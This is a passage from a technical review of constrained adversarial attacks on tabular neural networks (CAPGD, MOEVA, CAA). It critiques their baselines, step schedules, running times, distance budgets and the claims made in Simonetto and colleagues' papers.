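Pooling the five seeds favours CAPGD because each of its runs adds a new random start. CPGD, as published, starts from the original row and involves no randomness, so its five runs should be identical. But the extra starts explain little of the gap. With only the original-row start, CAPGD still reduced TabTransformer's robust accuracy on URL to 12.6%, compared with 91.9% for CPGD.

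### Why CAPGD fails on the botnet data

None of the three attacks found a single valid adversarial example on CTU-13. To find out why, Simonetto and colleagues divided its 360 constraints into four groups. Two of the groups contain one equation each, which involves 90 features and requires two sums of packet counts to agree. One equation covers packets sent and the other packets received. Another 34 rules limit packets to 1,500 bytes, and the remaining 324 put statistics for the same port in order, so that, for example, a minimum cannot exceed a maximum. They then ran CAPGD with only some of the rules in force:

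| Rules in force | RLN (%) | STG (%) | TabNet (%) | TabTransformer (%) | VIME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Only the equation for sent packets | 97.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| Only the 34 packet-size limits | 75.3 | 95.3 | 31.4 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| Only the 324 ordering rules | 97.2 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| A random tenth of the ordering rules | 85.2 | 95.3 | 43.0 | 95.1 | 11.3 |

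A single equation stops CAPGD on all five networks, and the equation for received packets gives the same result. The number of rules is therefore not the only obstacle, although it matters for the ordering rules. STG resists CAPGD even when only the packet-size limits apply, so its robustness may have little to do with the constraints.

CAPGD's repair operator probably cannot help with these equations, because they have a sum on the left instead of a single feature. Solving each equation for one packet count would let the operator apply, but the repaired count might turn negative or break an ordering rule. Simonetto and colleagues did not test this approach.

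They also removed one group of rules at a time, and CAPGD still never succeeded. This test is of limited value because when one equation is removed, the other still applies.

### A baseline that can hardly move

The size of CAPGD's lead depends on how well CPGD was set up. Simonetto and colleagues give CPGD's step size at iteration $k$ as

$$\eta^{(k)} = \varepsilon \times 10^{-\left(1+\left\lfloor k / \lfloor K/M \rfloor \right\rfloor\right)},$$

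where $K$ is the number of iterations, $M = 7$, and the brackets round down. The formula divides a long run into about seven stages and makes the steps ten times smaller at each new stage. With 1,000 iterations, as in the 2021 experiments, $\lfloor K/M \rfloor$ is 142. The attack would then take 142 steps of $\varepsilon/10$ before the first reduction, enough to cross the ball several times.

With ten iterations, $\lfloor 10/7 \rfloor$ is 1, so each stage lasts a single step. The steps are $0.1\varepsilon$, $0.01\varepsilon$, $0.001\varepsilon$ and so on. If the attack scales each gradient to length one, as the 2023 preprint describes, the greatest distance it can travel is

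$$\sum_{k=0}^{9} \varepsilon \times 10^{-(1+k)} \approx 0.11\,\varepsilon.$$

Even if all ten of CPGD's steps point the same way, the row moves only a ninth of the allowed distance, apart from what repair adds. CAPGD's first step is $2\varepsilon$.

Suppose loan amounts run from 0 to 40,000 dollars and are scaled to between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.5, an attack that changes only the loan amount could move it by 20,000 dollars, but CPGD could move it by at most 2,222. Whole-number columns with few values are even harder to change. CPGD's first step has length 0.05, while one unit of a count from 0 to 10 is 0.1 after scaling, so rounding back towards the original value after each step would keep that count fixed.

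The 2024 equations multiply the step size by the gradient without first scaling the gradient to length one. On that reading, the distance CPGD moves also depends on how steep the loss is, and CPGD could move further if the loss is very steep. Its first step would still be 20 times shorter than CAPGD's for the same gradient.

The schedule could explain why CPGD did worse in 2024 than in 2021. In 2021 it succeeded on 9.85% of the LCLD rows with a budget of 0.2, and in 2024 it succeeded on essentially none, even with a larger budget of 0.5. The two studies attacked different networks, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

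The ablations also suggest that adaptive steps are not the main reason CAPGD outperforms CPGD. Without them, CAPGD still reduced average robust accuracy on LCLD to 23.2%, compared with 67.7% for CPGD. A fairer baseline would be CPGD with a constant step of, say, $\varepsilon/4$ and the same starting points as CAPGD.

### The same attack in the 2023 preprint

In their November 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues had already compared CPGD and CAPGD on three of the five networks. They state the same budget, number of iterations and step schedule for CPGD as in 2024, but CPGD's results are very different. The table shows robust accuracy for networks with standard training:

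| Dataset | Network | CPGD, 2023 (%) | CPGD, 2024 (%) | CAPGD, 2023 (%) | CAPGD, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | RLN | 21.7 | 92.8 | 26.6 | 12.6 |
| URL | TabTransformer | 21.8 | 91.9 | 19.3 | 10.9 |
| URL | VIME | 54.7 | 90.7 | 58.2 | 56.3 |
| LCLD | RLN | 1.9 | 68.3 | 26.5 | 0.2 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 58.4 | 69.5 | 47.7 | 27.1 |
| LCLD | VIME | 13.7 | 67.0 | 36.9 | 2.6 |

In 2023, CPGD beat CAPGD in four of these six cases. It also beat CAPGD, mostly by a small margin, on all six adversarially trained URL and LCLD networks. Both attacks failed on CTU-13.

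Simonetto and colleagues almost certainly attacked the same URL networks in both papers. All three networks have the same accuracy before the attack, to the decimal, and MOEVA's results against them also match, including the variation between runs. The change on URL must therefore come from how they ran the gradient attacks. On LCLD, the accuracies before the attack differ by up to 1.1 points, so the networks or the test rows may have changed.

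The published step schedule is very unlikely to have produced both sets of figures. On the URL data, CPGD fooled RLN on 72.7% of the critical-class rows in 2023 and on 1.6% in 2024. According to the preprint, the gradient attacks used the default parameters of TorchAttacks, a public attack library. If those defaults replaced the schedule with a constant step, CPGD could have moved much further. Even a constant step of $\varepsilon/10$ reaches the edge of the ball in ten iterations.

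The 2023 CPGD results also vary slightly between seeds, although the attack as described has no random element. The 2023 code may have started CPGD from a random point, but this is a guess.

Simonetto and colleagues do not explain the change in the NeurIPS paper or its June 2024 preprint. Both versions describe CPGD as weak based on its original publication, and neither cites the 2023 figures. TabularBench's documentation lists only MOEVA, CAPGD and CAA as attacks, and gives cpgd.py as the file that implements CAPGD. Users therefore have no documented way to rerun the CPGD baseline.

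The size of CAPGD's improvement depends heavily on which CPGD results it is compared with. Averaged over the six cases in the table, robust accuracy under CAPGD was 18.3% in the 2024 experiments. Under CPGD, it was 80.0% in the same experiments but 28.7% in the 2023 ones. CAPGD's average is therefore about 62 points lower than CPGD's 2024 average and about 10 points lower than its 2023 average. The comparison with 2023 mixes results from two papers, but the URL networks appear to be the same in both.

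The claim that CAPGD covers all of CPGD's successes also depends on the version. Against VIME on URL, the 2023 CPGD succeeded on 37.8% of the critical-class rows and the 2024 CAPGD on 36.2%, so a single CAPGD run cannot have covered all of the 2023 CPGD's successes.

CAPGD also changed between the two papers, and its second starting point explains only part of the change. On LCLD, RLN's robust accuracy was 26.5% against the 2023 version and at most 5.3% against the 2024 version with any one component removed. The 2024 version is probably the strongest of the four, but the published results do not show how much of its advantage over CPGD would remain if CPGD were well tuned.

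### Misclassification and remaining violations

A June 2025 paper that Cordy co-authored, *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, provides a later comparison. It introduces CARDIFF, which alternates PGD steps with corrections from a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noisy data back into realistic data. Each correction also includes a small step that reduces the rule violations. The experiment used TabularBench's version of LCLD and measured robust accuracy along with $\Phi$, the sum of the squared violations of six relations:

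| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Constraint violation $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6 | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8 | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8 | 1.8 |

CAPGD misled the network most often but left the largest violations, about five times PGD's and eleven times CPGD's. This is surprising for an attack with penalties and a repair step.

The robust accuracy in this experiment probably counts every misclassified row as a successful attack, even if the row is invalid. Plain PGD ignores the relations, and none of its LCLD rows satisfied them in 2021, yet here it reaches a lower robust accuracy than CPGD. CAPGD's 30.8% would then not be comparable with its 2024 results, where an invalid row counts as a failure. The description of the experiment omits the budget, number of iterations and target network.

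Because $\Phi$ adds up squares, a few rows with large violations can dominate the average. An error of 12.6 units in every row gives about the same average as an error of 126 units in one row out of a hundred. CAPGD could therefore have produced many valid rows and a few with very large violations. CARDIFF's low average does not show that its rows would pass a strict check, since a small violation in every row would make them all invalid. Ranking the attacks requires the share of rows that are both misclassified and valid, which the comparison does not include.

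## CAA: a gradient attack followed by evolutionary search

On the botnet data, a single equation between packet counts makes CAPGD fail on every row. MOEVA, an evolutionary attack from 2021, fooled a botnet detector on every row it attacked, but it needs far more computation than CAPGD. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) first runs CAPGD on all rows, then runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD failed.

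### How MOEVA searches

MOEVA keeps a population of candidate rows, and in each generation it changes them at random and discards the worse ones. It uses only the model's output probability, not its weights or gradients, so it also works on random forests, but the attacker still has to know the constraints on the data.

The population starts as copies of the original row. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that copies worked better than random starting rows, which they attribute to the original row already satisfying every constraint. Each generation then has three steps:

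1. Crossover builds a child from two parent rows. It picks two cut points in the list of features and takes the stretch between them from one parent and the rest from the other.
2. Mutation shifts some of the child's features by random amounts. It skips features that the attacker cannot change and keeps the others within their bounds.
3. Selection scores all rows, old and new, and decides which ones survive.

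Crossover preserves rules about single features, because every value in the child comes from a parent that satisfied them, but it can break rules that relate several features. For example, one parent might have a loan of 10,000 dollars with an instalment of 332.14, and the other a loan of 9,500 dollars with an instalment of 315.54, at the same rate and term. If a cut falls between the two columns, the child may combine 9,500 dollars with 332.14, which is an impossible loan. If the child takes both columns from the same parent, the rule still holds.

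The 2021 paper is inconsistent about how MOEVA picks parents. The main text describes a binary tournament, which draws two rows and keeps the better one, while the appendix describes a random choice. Anyone reimplementing MOEVA has to choose between the two.

Selection uses three scores, and lower is better for each:

$$g_1(x) = h(x), \qquad g_2(x) = \|x - x_0\|_p, \qquad g_3(x) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega).$$

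Here $h(x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the critical class, and $x_0$ is the original row. MOEVA minimizes this probability, so it doesn't need the classification threshold.

CAPGD subtracts the penalties from the loss to get one number, but MOEVA keeps the three scores apart. One row dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. Consider four versions of a loan request:

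| Row | Default probability | Distance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 |

Row A dominates row C, and no row dominates A, B or the original. CAPGD would replace A with the invalid row B, but MOEVA can keep both.

MOEVA selects rows with a published method called R-NSGA-III. This method first keeps the rows that no other row dominates, then the rows dominated only by those, and so on until the population is full. If the last group is too large for the remaining places, it picks rows that represent different trade-offs between the three scores.

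This selection can also discard successful adversarial examples. As the search goes on, most of the population may consist of rows that do not dominate one another, and the selection has to drop some of them even if they are valid and misclassified. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues suspected that this was why a longer search against TabTransformer on the credit data did worse than a short one. With a population ten times larger, the success rate rose steadily with the number of generations, which supports their explanation, but the attack took 3.4 times as long.

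### Why random changes can keep rules that gradient steps break

A gradient step usually moves every changeable feature, so it disturbs nearly every equation relating the features, whereas mutation and crossover can leave most features unchanged. If a child differs from the original only in its number of open accounts, the instalment formula still holds without repair.

MOEVA also uses penalties differently. It only compares total penalties after changing a row, so flat or conflicting penalty gradients do not affect it. Its population contains valid rows from the start, so it does not have to recover from invalid ones. The total still mixes bytes, packets and dollars, so a rule measured in small units can dominate the comparison between two invalid rows. But a total of zero means the row is valid, whatever the units.

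Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA with only some of the botnet rules in force, as they had done with CAPGD. The robust accuracy of VIME was as follows:

| Rules in force | CAPGD (%) | CAA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 360 | 95.1 | 40.8 |
| Only the equation for sent packets | 95.1 | 2.8 |
| Only the 324 ordering rules | 95.1 | 19.0 |
| All except the ordering rules | 95.1 | 2.4 |

CAPGD never succeeded under these sets of rules, so all of CAA's successes came from MOEVA. The equation that stops CAPGD completely reduces MOEVA's success only slightly. The ordering rules reduce it more, perhaps because changing a minimum, maximum or sum easily puts it out of order with the other statistics for the same port. However, VIME is a favourable case, and MOEVA never succeeded against STG under any of these sets.

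The evolutionary search, MOEVA, still has difficulty satisfying exact equations when it has to change the features in them. In their 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues measured how often the attacks on TabTransformer satisfied each of nine LCLD constraints. Both gradient attacks, which repair dependent features, always satisfied all five equations, while MOEVA satisfied one equation 31.7% of the time and another 8.2%. These percentages probably count every row in MOEVA's final populations, because one broken equation makes a row invalid, yet MOEVA's success rate on the same network was about 79%. Even 8.2% of a population of 200 would be about 16 rows, and the attack needs only one that passes all the tests.

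### The algorithm

CAA takes a set of rows with their correct classes, the model, the rules $\Omega$ and the budget $\varepsilon$, and proceeds as follows:

1. Set aside the rows that the model already misclassifies.
2. Run CAPGD on the remaining rows.
3. Test each result for validity, misclassification and distance.
4. Store the results that pass and remove their original rows from the list.
5. Run MOEVA on the rows still on the list and apply the same test.
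6. Return any row that neither attack changed successfully in its original form.

In the 2024 experiments, MOEVA runs for 100 generations. Each generation adds 100 children to a population of 200 and keeps 200 of the resulting 300. The search therefore needs about 10,000 network predictions per attacked row, while CAPGD computes about 20 gradients.

On LCLD, TabTransformer misclassifies 305 of every 1,000 critical-class rows without any attack. CAPGD attacks the other 695 and succeeds on 424. MOEVA then attacks the remaining 271 and succeeds on 192. The network still classifies 79 rows correctly, so its robust accuracy under CAA is 7.9%. MOEVA alone would have left 107 rows correctly classified.

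Skipping MOEVA on the 424 rows doesn't lower the success rate, because one valid adversarial example is enough to count a row against the model. Apart from random variation, CAA succeeds on every row where either attack would have succeeded alone. Running MOEVA first would produce the same successes but take longer, because the slow attack would have to process all 695 rows.

MOEVA returns a whole population, but the test takes one changed row for each original, and the pseudocode doesn't show how one becomes the other. Presumably an attack succeeds if any row in the population passes. The 2023 pseudocode also omits the distance test, so if the code followed it, a row that repair had pushed over the distance budget would have counted as a success.

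### What each attack adds

CAPGD alone leaves a lower robust accuracy than MOEVA alone in 10 of the 20 combinations of dataset and network, including all five on WiDS. MOEVA is stronger in 8, and both fail completely in the other 2. These results are more even than CAA's design assumes, which is that gradient attacks on tables need less computation than search attacks but are less successful.

Simonetto and colleagues counted the rows on which each attack succeeded in at least one of five runs, over all datasets and networks. They included BF*, an earlier search attack by Kulynych, Kireev and colleagues. BF* searches a graph in which points are changed rows and links are permitted changes, looking for a short path to a misclassified row. It handles categorical and integer features but not relations between features.

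CAPGD was the only attack to succeed on 477 rows, MOEVA on 953, and BF* on 5. MOEVA and BF* also both succeeded on 357 rows that CAPGD missed, so adding MOEVA to CAPGD gains 1,310 rows. At least one attack succeeded on 8,047 rows. MOEVA succeeded on 94% of these and CAPGD on 84%.

Because CAPGD and MOEVA have limited budgets, MOEVA might have successfully attacked some of the 477 rows with a larger population or more generations. The counts measure how well these two settings complement each other, but don't prove that either method is unable to attack the remaining rows.

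On TabNet with the botnet data, BF*, which unlike CAPGD ignores all 360 relations, cut accuracy from 96.1% to 13.0%. It probably succeeds here because a short route changes few features and so tends to leave the relations intact. The result suggests that changing few features matters at least as much as optimising the penalties.

### Running time

The next table adds up the published running times for the five networks on each dataset, in seconds:

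| Dataset | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | BF* | CAA compared with MOEVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 14 | 474 | 218 | 594 | 54% less time |
| LCLD | 14 | 351 | 186 | 1,395 | 47% less time |
| WiDS | 16 | 306 | 223 | 16,726 | 27% less time |
| CTU-13 | 29 | 565 | 639 | 2,671 | 13% more time |

Over all 20 combinations, CAA takes about a quarter less time than MOEVA. The advertised fivefold speedup is the best case, RLN on LCLD, where the time falls from 50 seconds to 10. CAPGD fooled RLN on nearly every row within a second, so MOEVA spent almost all of those 10 seconds on the few remaining rows. Part of MOEVA's running time apparently doesn't depend on the number of rows. In the TabTransformer example, MOEVA had to process 39% of the rows. If its running time were proportional to the number of rows, that would have taken about 48 seconds, plus 5 for CAPGD, but the measured total was 83.

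On CTU-13, CAPGD never succeeds, so CAA only adds CAPGD's running time to MOEVA's. Simonetto and colleagues put the overhead below 14%. That is true of the average over the five networks, but for TabNet the time rises from 157 to 182 seconds, or 16%. They also say that CAA is faster than MOEVA in 4 out of 5 settings, but in their table it is faster in 15 out of 20.

CAA saves more time when the gradient attack succeeds more often, so the saving tends to be smaller for the robust networks that a defender most wants to test. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues timed an earlier version of CAA on networks before and after adversarial training. For RLN on URL with standard training, CAA took 16 seconds, compared with 77 for MOEVA. After adversarial training, CAA took 67 seconds and MOEVA took 79. For the adversarially trained TabTransformer on LCLD, CAA took 126 seconds and MOEVA took 129.

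BF* is much slower than CAA on most networks. On WiDS, it took nearly three hours to attack TabNet, 418 times as long as CAA's 25 seconds. BF* was faster than CAA in three cases, but in each it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points or less.

### The claim of 17 settings out of 20

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 settings. The results table does not support this if "outperforms" means a strictly lower robust accuracy:

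| Result for CAA | Settings |
|---|---|
| Lower robust accuracy than every other attack | 14 |
| Same as MOEVA (all on CTU-13) | 5 |
| Higher than BF* (STG on LCLD) | 1 |

The June 2024 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues and the final conference version contain the same claim and robust accuracies. The main text of both says that CAA is best in all cases but one, which is correct if ties count. The figure of 17 may come from adding the three ties on CTU-13 in which MOEVA had some success to the 14 clear wins. In the other two ties, no attack succeeded on any row. The abstract is also slightly off in giving 21.9 points as CAA's largest advantage over MOEVA. The main text gives 21.7, which matches the table (24.1% against 2.4% for VIME on LCLD).

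CAA's one loss was against STG, where BF* reduced accuracy to 53.0% and CAA to 53.6%, but BF* took 3.4 times as long. Some of CAA's 14 wins are just as narrow. For STG on URL, CAA reduces accuracy to 58.0% and MOEVA to 58.2%, with a confidence interval of about ±0.8 points.

The count is weak evidence of CAA's strength, because an attack that combines the successes of CAPGD and MOEVA can hardly do worse than either. The size of its gain over the better of the two is more informative, and this exceeds 5 points in only two settings, both on URL (6.8 for VIME and 6.5 for TabNet). The only outside competitor in the table is BF*, which cannot handle relations. The table omits FENCE, which can handle some of them.

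### The CPGD stage in the 2023 version

The 2023 version of CAA ran CPGD, CAPGD and MOEVA in that order, supposedly from fastest to slowest. CPGD was much faster than CAPGD on CTU-13, taking about 1 second instead of 11. On LCLD it saved little or no time, and against RLN it took longer (2.5 seconds, compared with 1.4 for CAPGD).

Simonetto and colleagues (2024) explain why their comparison includes only one gradient attack, though they do not discuss the removal of CPGD. CAPGD had succeeded on every row where CPGD succeeded, so a CPGD stage would have added running time but no successes.

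That reason depends on CPGD's weak 2024 results. Its 2023 results were much stronger, and dropping it then could have made CAA succeed less often. Dropping it later doesn't seem to have weakened CAA, probably because CAPGD had improved. On URL, RLN's robust accuracy was 12.3% under the three-stage CAA and 10.8% under the two-stage CAA. For TabTransformer and VIME, the two versions differ by at most 0.3 points.

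## Distance limits: what an L2 budget means for mixed features

CAA's final test accepts a changed row only if its L2 distance from the original is at most the budget ε. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues set ε to 0.5 on every dataset and chose the L2 norm because they thought it suited both numeric and categorical features. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues had described a convention of using L∞ for continuous features, L1 for yes/no features and L2 for a mixture of the two. How far a distance of 0.5 lets a feature move depends on how that feature is scaled. The figures below assume the scaling of the 2021 paper, in which every feature runs from 0 to 1.

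### Numeric features

The scaled change in a feature is the real change divided by the feature's observed range. A budget of 0.5 therefore lets one numeric feature move by half its range if no other feature changes. When several features move, their squared scaled changes can add up to at most 0.25, so an attack can move four features by a quarter of their ranges, or 25 features by a tenth.

In a valid row, a single feature often can't use the whole L2 budget, because related features must change with it. If loans run up to 40,000 dollars and instalments up to 1,600, the amount of a 36-month loan at 1% a month can change by about 15,400 dollars instead of 20,000, because the instalment must change too. One decision by the applicant therefore uses budget in two columns. In CTU-13, which records sums, minimums and maximums for each port, one added connection can use budget in many more.

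A feature's range depends on its most extreme values in the training data. Suppose most borrowers earn around 65,000 dollars a year but one reports 10 million. Doubling an income of 65,000 dollars then moves the row a distance of only 0.0065, and an attack could add almost 5 million dollars without exceeding the budget. If the highest income were 250,000 dollars, the same doubling would move the row 0.26.

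### Flags and categories

Flipping a yes/no feature moves it across its whole range, a distance of 1. Changing a category moves one one-hot column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, a distance of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} \approx 1.41$. Both changes exceed the budget of 0.5, and the attack can't make them partially because fractional values in these columns make the row invalid. With this scaling, every valid row within the budget has the same yes/no values and categories as the original.

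Whole-number features with few values have the same problem. If a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, switching it moves the row an L2 distance of 1. If the lender also allowed 48 months, changing the term from 36 to 48 would move the row exactly 0.5. But the instalment formula would then force a change in the instalment, the amount or the rate, which would put the row over budget, so a valid attack still could not change the term.

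The released code's documentation doesn't specify whether the attacks scale categories this way. In TabularBench, the CAPGD and CAA classes take a scaler object that transforms the inputs, but its effect on one-hot columns isn't described. The MOEVA class accepts a function that preprocesses rows before measuring distance, and the default function isn't explained either. A user can check by encoding two rows that differ in a single category and measuring the distance between them.

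The scaling would have to be unusual for a category change to fit:

| Scaling of flag and category columns | Distance for flipping a flag | Distance for changing a category |
|---|---|---|
| Each column runs from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Each column runs from 0 to 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Each column divided by its standard deviation (flag set in half the rows, each category in a fifth) | 2 | 3.54 |
| Each column runs from 0 to 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

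Unless the code shrinks the categorical columns to about a third of the numeric range, the attacks cannot change a categorical feature within ε = 0.5, even though they can process such features. The robust accuracies at that budget then cover only changes to numeric features, and leave out cases such as an applicant who gets a loan by stating a different purpose for it.

CAA's default budget is also unclear, because TabularBench gives 8/255 in the class signature and 0.3 in the description below it. The classes also take a "margin for epsilon", which defaults to 0.05 in CAPGD and 0.01 in CAA. The documentation doesn't define this margin, but it probably limits the gradient search to a slightly smaller ball, so that a row still passes the distance test after rounding or repair.

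### The same budget on tables of different widths

The maximum L2 distance between two rows with $n$ features between 0 and 1 is $\sqrt{n}$. Simonetto and colleagues calculated it in 2021 as about 6.9 for LCLD and 27.5 for CTU-13. The next table compares each dataset's maximum with the 2021 and 2024 budgets. The last column shows how far each feature could move if all moved equally.

| Dataset | Columns | $\sqrt{n}$ | ε in 2021 | ε in 2024 | Equal change in every column, 2024 |
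|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 47 | 6.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.073 |
| URL | 63 | 7.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| WiDS | 186 | 13.6 | – | 0.5 | 0.037 |
| CTU-13 | 756 | 27.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.018 |

Between the two papers, the budget rose by a factor of 2.5 on LCLD and fell by a factor of eight on CTU-13. Even with the same ε on both datasets, an attack that spreads its changes over the whole row can change each column four times as much on LCLD as on CTU-13.

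The maximum $\sqrt{n}$ also overstates how far a valid row can be from the original. Two rows can differ in at most two of a categorical feature's one-hot columns, however many there are. In CTU-13, an attacker can change only 432 of the 756 features, which limits the distance to at most $\sqrt{432} \approx 20.8$.

An attack can still succeed with a budget that is small relative to $\sqrt{n}$. Simonetto and colleagues also used ε = 0.2 on a malware dataset with 24,222 features, where the maximum distance is about 156, and MOEVA found valid adversarial examples against a random forest for 39.3% of the rows. On CTU-13, they tried budgets from 0.5 to 8 and got similar results. The smaller budget used in 2024 is therefore unlikely to be the main reason MOEVA did worse on CTU-13 that year, especially as it also ran for a tenth as many generations.

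The 2021 paper set its budgets so that both attacks would succeed often enough to measure the effect of defences. On LCLD, it also took into account that MOEVA did not improve noticeably beyond ε = 0.2. This is a sensible way to set up a defence experiment, but it doesn't establish that a lender would overlook a change of 0.2 or accept that the original and altered rows describe the same applicant.

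### The sweep from 0.25 to 5

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA with four budgets and left its other settings unchanged. Robust accuracy was as follows:

| Dataset | Network | ε = 0.25 (%) | ε = 0.5 (%) | ε = 1 (%) | ε = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 31.5 | 8.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| URL | RLN | 36.5 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| URL | VIME | 69.7 | 49.5 | 15.9 | 0.4 |
| URL | STG | 81.4 | 58.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 |
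| URL | TabNet | 21.9 | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 23.8 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| LCLD | RLN | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LCLD | VIME | 17.0 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| LCLD | STG | 59.5 | 53.6 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| CTU-13 | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 86.5 |
| CTU-13 | RLN | 95.2 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| CTU-13 | VIME | 56.1 | 40.8 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
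| CTU-13 | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU-13 | TabNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WiDS | TabTransformer | 61.9 | 45.9 | 22.6 | 2.6 |
| WiDS | RLN | 69.8 | 60.9 | 41.5 | 2.2 |
| WiDS | VIME | 61.4 | 50.3 | 27.8 | 8.4 |
| WiDS | STG | 70.3 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 7.8 |
| WiDS | TabNet | 29.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

On URL and WiDS, robust accuracy depends heavily on the choice of ε. STG looks fairly robust on URL at ε = 0.25 but has only 16.1% robust accuracy at ε = 1. The ranking of the networks also changes, with TabNet the most vulnerable on URL at 0.25 and TabTransformer at 0.5. Robust accuracy therefore means little without its ε, norm and scaling, and results at one budget can't show how quickly a network's accuracy falls as ε grows.

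The budget has little effect on CTU-13. VIME's accuracy falls from 56.1% to 34.0% and then stops falling, and STG's does not change. The main obstacle there is probably finding valid rows, not the distance limit.

Simonetto and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that if ε is large enough, even a genuine row from the other class counts as an adversarial example. On LCLD, the largest budget, ε = 5, covers most of the maximum possible distance of 6.9. Apart from the features the attacker can't change, a row at that distance could describe a different applicant with a good credit history, whom the network is right to accept. Results at ε = 5 are therefore more useful for testing the attack than for estimating a lender's risk.

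### When a larger budget makes the attack weaker

In five rows of the table, robust accuracy rises when the budget grows from 1 to 5. Four of these rows are on LCLD, including STG (38.5% to 48.9%) and TabTransformer (2.2% to 7.1%), and the fifth is TabNet on WiDS.

This can't be a property of the networks. Every row within distance 1 of the original is also within distance 5, so each valid adversarial example that CAA found at ε = 1 still counts at ε = 5. If $r(\varepsilon)$ is the robust accuracy under the best possible attack and $\hat r(\varepsilon)$ is the accuracy measured under CAA, then

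$$r(5) \;\le\; r(1) \;\le\; \hat r(1).$$

STG's true robust accuracy at ε = 5 is therefore at most 38.5%. Its measured robust accuracy under CAA was 48.9%, so CAA missed valid adversarial examples for at least 104 of every 1,000 critical-class rows. For TabTransformer, it missed them for at least 49 of every 1,000.

CAPGD is the likely cause. MOEVA's published algorithm doesn't use ε during the search, so a larger budget only makes its final test easier to pass. CAPGD's step sizes and random start, however, scale with ε. If the attack scales the gradient to length one, its first step at ε = 5 has length 10, which is more than the longest possible distance on LCLD. Clipping to the bounds then leaves many features at their minimum or maximum. After five halvings the step is still 0.31, compared with 0.06 at ε = 1. Ten iterations are probably too few to get from such an extreme row back to one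 that satisfies LCLD's non-linear relations.

The remedy is to run the attack at several smaller budgets as well and keep every success. This adds little computation, since CAPGD takes only seconds, and it can only lower the measured accuracy. For STG on LCLD, it would bring the accuracy at ε = 5 down to 38.5% or less.

A rise in the accuracy curve proves that the attack missed examples, but CAA could also miss the same kind of row at every budget and still produce a steady fall. The sweep doesn't directly show whether CAA missed examples at ε = 0.5, the budget of the main experiments, because no accuracy rises between 0.25 and 0.5.

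### Other norms

Besides L∞, the main alternatives to L2 are

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}.$$

L1 adds up the changes, and L0 counts the columns that changed (it isn't strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same). Four changes to a row show how the measures differ:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numeric features, each by a tenth of its range | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 10 |
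| One numeric feature by half its range | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One flag flipped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One category changed | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

L∞ favours small changes spread over the whole row. It is easy to interpret, since ε = 0.05 means that no feature moves by more than 5% of its range. But it handles categories badly, because any budget below 1 rules out all changes to flags and categories, and a budget of 1 lets every feature take any value.

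Under L1, one large change counts the same as many small ones with the same total. Flags and categories can therefore share a budget with numeric features without the squaring that makes small changes count for almost nothing under L2. A budget of 2 would allow one category change, two flag flips, or moving four numeric features by half their ranges. L1 distance still depends on the observed ranges, so a single extreme income would distort it as much as it distorts L2.

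L0 suits an attacker whose effort grows with each field they falsify, or a reviewer who checks a few fields per application. It ignores the size of a change, so raising an income from 65,000 dollars to 10 million counts the same as raising it by one dollar. A fair count should also treat a change of category as one changed feature, not two changed columns. L0 has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack needs a separate method for choosing which features to change. CaFA, for example, limits the number of changed features only in its solver stage.

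The released version of CAPGD supports only L∞ and L2 distances. Simonetto and colleagues describe their methods as generalisable to other distances, which is plausible, but CAPGD would need a new projection for each one. MOEVA would be easier to adapt, because it only has to calculate and compare candidates' distances.

### Weights for each feature

A weighted norm gives each feature its own price:

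$$\|W\delta\|_2 = \Big(\sum_i w_i^2\,\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \varepsilon.$$

If the L2 distance multiplies each feature's change by a weight $w_i$, feature $i$ can move by at most $\varepsilon / w_i$ on its own. With ε = 0.5 and a weight of 0.25 on each one-hot column, changing a category would use a distance of 0.35 and leave 0.35 for numeric features, because squared distances add. A low weight could bring a category change within the budget, and a high weight on income could offset its long tail. Multiplying each column by its weight has the same effect, so CAPGD's L2 version could use this budget without a new projection.

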